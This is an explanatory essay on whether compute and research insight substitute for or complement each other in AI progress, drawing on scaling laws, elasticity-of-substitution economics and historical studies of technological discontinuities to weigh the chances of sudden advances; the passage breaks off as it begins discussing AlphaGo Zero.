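# Compute and insight as substitutes or complements in AI progress, and what this implies for sudden advances

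## Compute, insight and how AI capability is produced

AI improves when developers train systems with more computing power, or compute, and when researchers have insights, meaning new ideas about how to build or train those systems. Forecasters, economists and AI researchers disagree about how compute and insight interact. More chips may make up for a lack of ideas, or they may be of little use until someone finds the right idea. Whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps depends a good deal on which of these is closer to the truth.

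Suppose that chips keep improving for five years while nobody finds an idea on which some ability depends, say the ability to go on learning new skills after training has ended. Progress towards that ability could continue regardless, if a large enough model of the old design gets there by brute force. It could stall. Or it could stall and then leap, because once somebody had the idea, developers would try it on far bigger machines than existed when the search began. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at 4.1 times a year, which comes to almost 1,200 times over five years. (Epoch AI, the research institute that published their estimate, now puts it at about 5 times a year.)

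Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when neither is much use without the other. If AI research is missing an idea, progress continues if more compute can substitute for it, but if compute and insight are complements, progress stalls until someone finds the idea, and may then leap.

### Compute and its uses

Strictly speaking, compute is the number of arithmetic operations available for a purpose. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-2, from 2019, took about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and that its GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵.

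Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to produce one finished model, such as GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Experiment compute is used for trial runs that test ideas, such as training a small model to see whether a new design beats the old one, or doing a medium-scale rehearsal before committing to an expensive run. Inference compute is used to run finished models, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for the developer's own engineers.

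Final training runs account for a small part of AI developers' spending on research and development compute. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released. These figures rest on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Trial runs make up an unknown part of the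 remainder, which also covers the generation of synthetic training data and models that are never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation performed is probably lower than their share of spending.

Anthropic's spending followed the same pattern in the first half of 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute, of which at most 27% went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models, which the filing does not separate.

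Looking only at training compute can easily mislead. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments, because the company's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Two examples of insight

Until about 2017 the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. The Transformer, a design from researchers at Google, compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Another insight concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers had followed a 2020 rule from OpenAI researchers, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues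 at DeepMind showed that this rule made models too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and demonstrated a better balance with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace most of the efficiency gains they measured to these two changes.

The Chinchilla result can be stated in one sentence and adopted for free, but its value depends on the developer's compute budget. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that, at the scale of the largest models of the time, it cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the model's size.

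### Pricing ideas in compute

Statements like that one need a way to express an idea as a quantity of compute, and scaling laws supply it. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how a model's errors shrink as the run grows. Ho and colleagues start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla:

$$\text{loss} = \text{floor} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

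The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the amount of text it trains on; *a*, *b*, *α* and *β* are constants that researchers estimate. The floor is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so more compute allows a larger model, more text, or both.

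Returns to compute diminish steeply. If each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by a tenth, halving that part takes between six and seven doublings, or nearly a hundred times the compute. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. Measures of ability closer to practical use behave similarly. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools results from many standard tests into a single score. A tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, according to the slope that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes from Epoch AI's data. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

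A researcher can use such a curve to measure how far along it an idea moves a model. If an old algorithm needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10²⁴, the new algorithm has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, because the old one needs three times the compute to match it. Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early measurement. It tracked the least compute that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass used half as much compute.

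Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new algorithm, which is three times as efficient, has the equivalent of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one. If training compute also grows 4.1 times in the same year, effective compute grows 12.3 times. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, training compute grew about 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and algorithms became about 80 times more efficient, so effective compute grew about 800,000 times.

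These gains apply only to the tasks on which they are measured, so they should not be read as gains in general ability. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the gain as the ratio *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model with some enhancement and *C′* is the compute a model without it would need to perform as well. The paper estimates the gain for techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Toolformer, a small language model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took 20 times more compute to train, so the gain on those tests is above 20, but this does not make Toolformer better than GPT-3 in general. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and ratings, has a gain above 3,900 for following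 instructions and no gain on many other language tests.

Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute also assumes that the two are substitutes, because a threefold gain in either counts the same at any scale and whatever the level of the other. A chart of effective compute therefore can't be evidence that compute makes up for missing ideas, since that assumption is built into the measure. If the old algorithm could never reach a result with any amount of compute, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value and the accounting fails. Hernandez and Brown recognized a version of this problem. They measured how much less compute newer methods need to reach old results, but thought that abilities nobody had before were probably the larger part of progress.

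### Two stages of production

So far the algorithms have simply been there. Somebody has to find them, and finding them also takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two processes, and in simplified form their model is a pair of equations:

$$C = F(A, T) \qquad\qquad \dot{A} = G(L, E, A)$$

In stage one, algorithms of efficiency *A* and training compute *T* produce a capability *C*. In stage two, researchers *L* and experiment compute *E* produce improvements to the algorithms; the dot over *A* stands for its rate of change. *A* also appears on the right of the second equation because past discoveries can make the next one easier by providing tools, or harder by using up the simple ideas. The full model also includes data in stage one and research by AI systems in stage two.

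The inputs can combine differently at the two stages. If the effective-compute picture holds, a laboratory whose algorithms are three times as efficient as last year's can rebuild last year's model with a third of the training compute, so algorithms and training compute are substitutes at stage one. But if the same laboratory had ten times as many researchers and no more chips for experiments, they would think of more ideas than they could test, so researchers and experiment compute are complements in this laboratory. Small trials on cheap hardware only partly ease this shortage of compute, because many ideas, in the words of Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

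The reverse combination is equally coherent, and each half has real examples. At stage two, compute can substitute for researchers. Hernandez and Brown list architecture search among the sources of their 44-fold gain, and in architecture search a program automatically tries many network designs that researchers would otherwise test by hand. At stage one, some ideas help only when combined with a lot of compute. Davidson and colleagues note that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps large models more than small ones.

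In the imagined five years without a key idea, stage one determines whether the missing idea holds the ability back at all, and stage two determines whether more money and chips would produce the idea sooner. Evidence about one stage doesn't automatically apply to the other. For instance, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to improvements in language models between 2012 and 2023 than new algorithms did. This result concerns stage one, because it counts the compute used to train the models in their dataset but leaves out any compute used to discover the algorithms.

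### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Nobody observes *A* directly. Researchers usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. If training compute rose tenfold between two models, and the newer one performs as well as the old design would have with thirty times its original compute, they count the remaining factor of 3 as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual, the growth in an economy's output that labour and capital don't explain, which economists conventionally attribute to technology.

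Ho and colleagues fitted their scaling law to some 200 models and let efficiency rise at a steady rate with the calendar year. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore a residual that includes any improvement over time that didn't come from more parameters or more text. Better data is probably the largest such improvement. Anson Ho, a joint first author of that study, has since written in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. He agrees with much of the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the gain came from cleaner, better-chosen and machine-written training text, though he isn't sure that the numbers add up.

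Some of the leftover is uncounted compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A developer already at the frontier also has no larger model to imitate.

Differences between developers also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were all algorithmic progress, it would be a factor of 5 in a month, or about 240 million in a year. Nobody, including Ho, believes that figure. Smaller errors of this kind are much harder to spot in a trend that looks reasonable. For example, AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through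 the training images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one.

The residual therefore measures insight only loosely. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Ho. A developer that buys better examples from such a supplier, and trains on them with the same methods and compute as before, will show algorithmic progress even if no one there has had a new idea.

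## What makes two inputs substitutes or complements

Many pairs of inputs are both substitutes and complements. A laboratory that loses some of its researchers can often keep up its pace by using more chips to search for designs automatically, and the researchers who stay also get more done when they have more chips. Compute and researchers are therefore substitutes if the test is whether one can replace the other, and complements if the test is whether more of one makes the other more productive.

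### Three tests

Two inputs are substitutes to the extent that more of one can make up for less of the other while output stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI researchers who design and select their experiments more carefully can get by with fewer of them, and so with less compute.

One input reinforces another if having more of it raises the value of an additional unit of the other, which economists call its marginal product. For example, compute reinforces research labour if doubling a laboratory's chips lets the next researcher it hires test more ideas.

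The ceiling test is whether output approaches a limit when one input grows indefinitely and the other stays fixed. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement by AI expect such a limit because, as Whitfill and Wu explain, researchers eventually have to test new ideas in experiments that take a lot of compute. On this view, a shortage of chips would eventually limit the progress of even a billion brilliant researchers.

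Stern (2008), in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, classifies ten ways to measure these relationships and argues that each suits a different purpose. All ten developed from the elasticity of substitution that John Hicks introduced in 1932. The debate about AI mostly uses Hicks's elasticity, written σ (sigma), which measures how strongly the ratio of two inputs responds to their relative price.

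Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay. A laboratory that wants the same output at the lowest cost will then multiply its compute per researcher by 2^σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 2, the laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about 1.4 times as much, which doesn't offset the lower price, so compute's share falls. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same. Economists call two inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. One gross complement can still partly replace the other, since the laboratory with a σ of 0.5 also shifts from researchers towards chips. Whitfill and Wu use this response to prices to estimate σ for AI companies, and they get one estimate above 1 and one below.

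### The constant-elasticity formula

Most of the argument about AI uses a formula in which σ is the same for every mix of inputs:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

For research on new algorithms, *Y* is the pace of progress, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is the work of researchers, whether human or AI. We measure all three relative to today, so *K* = *L* = 1 gives *Y* = 1. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and at today's mix, 1% more compute raises *Y* by about *α*%. The exponent *ρ* (rho) is at most 1 and determines how well the inputs replace each other. (Some textbooks give it the opposite sign.) The formula can also describe a finished model's abilities, with training compute as *K* and the efficiency of the algorithms as *L*.

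Growiec and Mućk (2015), in *Isoelastic Elasticity of Substitution Production Functions*, set out three special cases. When *ρ* is 1, the formula becomes a weighted sum, *αK* + (1−*α*)*L*. The inputs are then perfect substitutes, so a unit of one replaces a fixed amount of the other, however much of each the laboratory has. As *ρ* approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes a product, *K*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. As *ρ* falls towards minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and output becomes the minimum of *K* and *L*. Lorries and drivers are close to this case, because adding a second lorry doesn't help if there is only one driver.

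The product causes most of the confusion because it passes both the replacement test and the reinforcement test. With *α* = 0.5, output is the square root of *K* × *L*. A laboratory with 4 units of compute and 4 units of researchers has an output of 4, as does one with 16 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers. Quadrupling compute therefore makes up for losing three-quarters of the researchers, which is replacement. The product also shows reinforcement, because the marginal product of researchers is half the square root of *K*/*L*, so quadrupling compute with the same researchers doubles the value of hiring one more.

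Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so each input can replace some of the other and also increases the gain from improving the other. A threefold gain in efficiency can replace two-thirds of the training compute, but it also adds a hundred times as much effective compute to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP as to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The reinforcement test in fact says very little about σ. Assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* derives the following equation for that case, rearranged here:

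$$F_{KL} = \frac{F_K \, F_L}{\sigma \, Y}$$

*F_K* and *F_L* are the marginal products of the two inputs, and *F_KL* is the amount by which more of one raises the marginal product of the other. For any finite σ the right-hand side is positive, so the inputs reinforce each other, and the effect is stronger when σ is lower. Researchers could therefore become more productive with more chips whether σ is 0.5 or 5.

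The reinforcement test also depends on how one measures output. Stern recounts that Hicks and his fellow economist Roy Allen tried to abolish the distinction in 1934 for this reason. The test requires a measurement, and they were studying consumers, whose satisfaction economists can rank but not measure. AI capability raises a similar problem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points whether the training run is large or small. Compute and algorithms reinforce each other if output is measured in effective compute, but not if it is measured in index points. The replacement test gives the same answer on both scales, because any two combinations of compute and algorithms that produce equally good models on one scale also do so on the other.

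### Deriving the ceiling

When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* is the same as 1 divided by *L*^|*ρ*|, so it shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. The second term in the brackets disappears and only the compute term remains:

$$Y \;\to\; \left[\alpha K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \alpha^{1/\rho} K$$

With *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 1, this limit is 2 raised to the power 1/|*ρ*|. It is 2 at *ρ* = −1, about 6 at −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and 1,024 at −0.1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, treats these numbers as maximum speed-ups in algorithmic progress. If *ρ* were −0.4, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however clever, could make algorithms improve at most about six times as fast as today without more compute.

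The table compares these limits with output after a large but finite increase in researchers, again with *α* = 0.5 and compute held at 1.

| *ρ* | σ | Output with 100 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 50.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30.3 | none |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 10 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
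| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.71 to 0.91 raises the ceiling about 180-fold, but it only doubles the output that a hundred times as many researchers would produce. It is therefore hard to tell from modest changes in the inputs where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. A high ceiling may also have no practical effect for a long time. At *ρ* = −0.1, even a million times as many researchers would raise output only about 109-fold, roughly a tenth of the limit.

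The ceiling also depends on *α*. With *ρ* at −0.4, it is about 20 if *α* is 0.3 and about 2.4 if *α* is 0.7. Setting *α* at 0.5 assumes that a little more compute would help as much as a few more researchers. Somebody would have to check whether that is true of today's laboratories.

The ceiling is also proportional to *K*, so if compute grows 4.1 times in a year, the ceiling does too. A σ below 1 therefore limits how much researchers can achieve with a given stock of chips, but sets no permanent limit on progress.

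Growiec and Mućk note that neither input is essential to production when σ is above 1. At *ρ* = 0.5, for example, a laboratory that lost every researcher would keep a quarter of its output. With the Cobb-Douglas product, where σ is exactly 1, it would lose all of its output. More compute can still raise output without limit in that case, but only if there is some insight to combine it with.

### Two limit cases

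If σ is below 1, the formula implies a ceiling on what a huge amount of compute can achieve with very little insight, and on what a huge amount of thought can achieve with very little compute. Extreme examples of each case suggest that the formula eventually breaks down.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any insight. With enough compute, a developer could in principle run a similar search by simulating a population of creatures and repeatedly selecting and varying those that solve problems best. Building the simulated world and deciding what counts as success would take a fixed amount of insight, and the rest would be compute. This makes it hard to believe that limited insight puts a low ceiling on what compute can achieve. But the example shows only that any ceiling lies above human intelligence, because nobody knows how much further such a search would get.

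The search would also take an enormous amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that it took a trillion times as much as today's largest training run. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, developers would need almost 20 years to reach that amount. In the meantime, a better idea could be very valuable, even though compute would eventually have replaced it.

Forethought's note describes the opposite extreme, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers could work out the arithmetic of neural networks in their heads, and so run every experiment without using any chips. Davidson, who thinks the example comes from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, accepts that nobody could do this in practice. But he concludes that a negative *ρ* can't be right in the absolute limit, because thought can in principle fully replace experiment compute.

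However, AI researchers run on chips too. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers equals inference compute times algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute each researcher needs. An AI that multiplies two numbers in its head performs vastly more operations than a chip that multiplies them directly, so Davidson's example moves compute from experiments to inference and uses more of it. The point would be clearer if the example used unlimited human mathematicians with pencils.

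Both cases show that σ probably isn't constant, but neither helps a forecaster much in estimating it at the mixes of compute and researchers that a laboratory might have in the next few years. σ could be below 1 across the whole practical range and above 1 only at extremes that nobody will reach. There is a precedent in ordinary economic data. Growiec and Mućk fitted a more flexible formula to American output since the Second World War and firmly rejected a constant σ between capital and labour. Their estimate stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined.

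### Better algorithms and the demand for chips

In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 and then R1, a model built on V3. According to Epoch AI, V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B after training on about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips, because a developer that can make the same model with a tenth of the compute would need only a tenth of the hardware.

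Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was among those who replied with the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource in total when greater efficiency makes it cheaper to use. Epoch AI agreed that spending on AI compute would probably rise but considered the analogy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption. More efficient cars have mostly saved their owners money, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it. Since efficiency has no consistent effect on total use, its effect on AI compute depends on the demand for AI.

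For example, suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient while the price of chips stays the same, so that a given amount of AI costs a third as much. If customers then buy twice as much AI, the industry needs a third fewer chips, but if they buy five times as much, it needs two-thirds more. The algorithms replace compute equally well in both cases, and the only difference is how much more AI customers buy when the price falls.

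The commentators who expected chip sales to fall applied the replacement test correctly but assumed that developers would keep making the same models for the same customers. Anyone who infers from rising chip sales that compute and insight are complements makes a similar mistake. Epoch AI argued that spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy. If that elasticity is above 1, AI's share of total spending rises as AI gets cheaper.

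Epoch AI described two ways in which better algorithms could raise spending. The first is a performance effect, in which a more efficient algorithm makes the largest training runs more attractive because the same money buys a better model. This requires an idea that still works at large scale, as Epoch expected V3's main innovations to do. Training a small model to copy a larger one, by contrast, mostly gives more developers access to existing abilities. The second is a substitution effect, in which businesses shift spending to AI as it becomes cheaper and better and replaces other inputs to production, above all human labour.

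The history of computing offers evidence that computing can be either a substitute for other goods or a complement to them. The economist William Nordhaus estimates that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, as expected if computing were a gross substitute for other goods. After the dot-com crash the share fell, even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that people had bought most of the computing they wanted, just as a second mobile phone adds little to the first.

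AI might follow the same path. If its abilities levelled off near those of chatbots, better algorithms would mainly cut the cost of providing chatbots once everyone had a good one. An AI that could do most jobs would have a far larger market. In the United States, wages and other pay come to about 60% of GDP and spending on computing hardware to about 0.6%, so compute's share could in principle grow a hundredfold. People disagree about chip sales largely because they disagree about how much more AI will be able to do.

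Epoch AI also cited the deep-learning era, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. This refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it's much weaker evidence that they increase it. New products and investor enthusiasm could have driven spending up even if better algorithms would have reduced it by themselves.

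Compute spending has kept rising since DeepSeek's releases, at least at the two companies with comparable figures. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise by about 80% from 2024 to 2025, and Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI spent on research and inference combined in all of 2024. Neither company saw the immediate fall in demand that many people predicted. This doesn't rule out saturation, because Epoch AI expected spending to rise in the near term even if the AI market eventually became saturated.

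## What counts as a lumpy advance

The elasticity of substitution measures how far compute can make up for missing insight. It doesn't show how large insights are or when they arrive, and sudden advances depend on both. People who expect AI to leap ahead often call its progress lumpy, but the word has at least four meanings:

- Insights differ greatly in size, and a few large ones supply most of the gain. This is lumpy progress in the strict sense.
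- A measured trend jumps well above the level that earlier progress would have led people to expect. Such a jump is a discontinuity, whatever its cause.
- Many small insights reach a threshold. Each does little by itself, and an ability appears only when the last of them is in place.
- Growth is fast but smooth. Training compute that grows 4.1 times a year, for example, rises by only about 12% in any one month.

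The first nuclear bomb shows why small insights don't guarantee smooth progress. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. In between, physicists and engineers solved many separate problems, including how to produce enough uranium and plutonium. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks people overlook that problem when they credit the bomb's suddenness to physics alone. No solution increased the power of any actual bomb until the whole set was complete. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* compares the final step in such a process to adding a missing gear.

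The bomb also involves a physical threshold, which Grace treats separately from the history of explosives. As engineers add fissile material to a pile, it changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking of this change. They are asking how a single AI system might behave once it can improve itself, which is a different question from how abruptly research produces better systems.

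### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity by how many years early a result came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly departed from it.

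The researchers chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped and found historical data on 38 trends. In 20 of these trends they counted 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Many of the earlier trends were too noisy or sparse for the jump to mean much, and only 14 discontinuities were both large and robust. Ten events caused them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
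- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps, so the share in technology generally is probably lower, although the researchers may have missed some jumps in trends they followed only briefly.

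Grace nevertheless concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. She also noticed that they tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in fourteen at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If that pattern is real, a discontinuity is a sign of more fast progress to come, but Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

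The survey leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than extra resources do, which Grace lists as a question for later work. There are examples of both. The superconductor belonged to a class of ceramics that physicists had not expected to superconduct at such temperatures. The *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a giant ship would be a good idea.

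The transatlantic flight of 1919 did not need a sudden insight or investment. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further every year, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Intercontinental missiles broke the speed record for delivering weapons in the same way in 1957, and Grace thinks anyone following the trend in rockets could have predicted it.

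Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though the researchers had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

However, ten years is a demanding standard in a field that moves this fast. If training compute grows 4.1 times a year, an insight with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 is worth about 3.3 years of compute growth. An insight worth ten years would need a gain of more than a million. An insight could therefore transform AI without counting as even a moderate discontinuity.

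### The case against a jump at human-level AI

Before completing the survey, AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that progress would jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but considered the question open (*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*).

One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever found it would gain a great deal at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. Anyone making this argument would need some reason to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

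Another argument is that humans achieve far more than other apes, although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in the design of a mind may have enormous effects. But evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do physics or build cities, and the difference could come more from language and shared knowledge than from better individual brains.

A third argument is that developers could copy the first AGI cheaply, so millions of them would appear at once. AI Impacts compared this to a new audio player, which spreads quickly but only replaces a slightly worse audio player on each machine. Copying can't create a jump, though it can amplify one if the new system is far better than its predecessor.

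The argument from payoff thresholds, which is harder to dismiss, is that a small technical improvement might make a system much more valuable, just as a slightly better boat might be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts responded by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets reach 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while the value buyers get for their money hardly changes.

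Nuclear weapons partly fit this account. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump in explosive power per kilogram was equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but finds no clear improvement in power per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* likewise estimates that the first bombs cost about as much per unit of explosive power as conventional explosives. By 1950, however, killing the same number of people cost about a tenth as much with nuclear weapons as with firebombing.

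The imaginary gun makers also know exactly where the threshold is. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists generally didn't think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use, so nobody could have invested in them steadily beforehand. AI developers are in a similar position if they don't know which insight they lack.

The review of AGI also relied on a base rate of discontinuities that AI Impacts then called extremely low, and Grace's later count raised that rate. The replies to the individual arguments still hold, but the historical record is less reassuring than the researchers thought.

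### Hanson's argument from other research

The economist Robin Hanson also expects AI to advance without great leaps. His argument, which he explained to the researchers in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances, with a few big ones among them.
2. If the advances in a field were unusually unequal in size, its citations should be unusually unequal too.
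3. Citations are about equally unequal in every field.
4. AI research should therefore be no lumpier than other research.

If Hanson is right, no single team is likely to find an insight big enough to put it far ahead of everyone else, and people should see human-level AI coming. Suppose it will take 200 years on average. If it depended on one great discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year would be 0.5%. If it needs thousands of small steps and researchers know they are less than halfway, the chance is far lower.

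To support his claim about small advances, Hanson cites locomotives, whose biggest improvements in speed or efficiency were a small part of the total. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which spreads out its effect. But this smooths progress only if each small idea makes the big one work a little better. The nuclear bomb also needed many small ideas, but it didn't work at all until the last one was in place, so the advance came as a jump.

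Research on citations broadly supports Hanson about their distribution. In 2008 Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. They found that most fields then followed the same lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the count has a bell-shaped distribution. A later re-examination by Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, described in *Science of science* (2022), found that some fields still differ. The fit is also better without uncited papers. *On the Heterogeneous Distributions in Paper Citations* (2018), an analysis of 42 million papers, found that the number of citations a paper gains in a year is roughly lognormally distributed in all disciplines, except in the year of publication.

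*Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) attributes the shape of this common distribution to differences in papers' "fitness", or how readily other researchers cite them. In physics, economics and mathematics, the natural logarithm of fitness has a standard deviation of about 1.1. If citations were distributed like fitness, the top 1% of papers would receive about 11% of citations and the top 10% about 43%.

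Hanson considers the distribution of citations not very lumpy, because most citations go to papers outside the top few. *Lumpiness* objects that such a distribution is already lumpy, and that ordinary lumpiness might be enough for one team to pull ahead. Hanson's premises support only his comparison of AI with other fields, and don't show that the largest advances in any field are small.

### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

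Hanson's main opponent in this debate is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, an event he calls "foom". In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero as new evidence for this view. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the board game Go only by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days.

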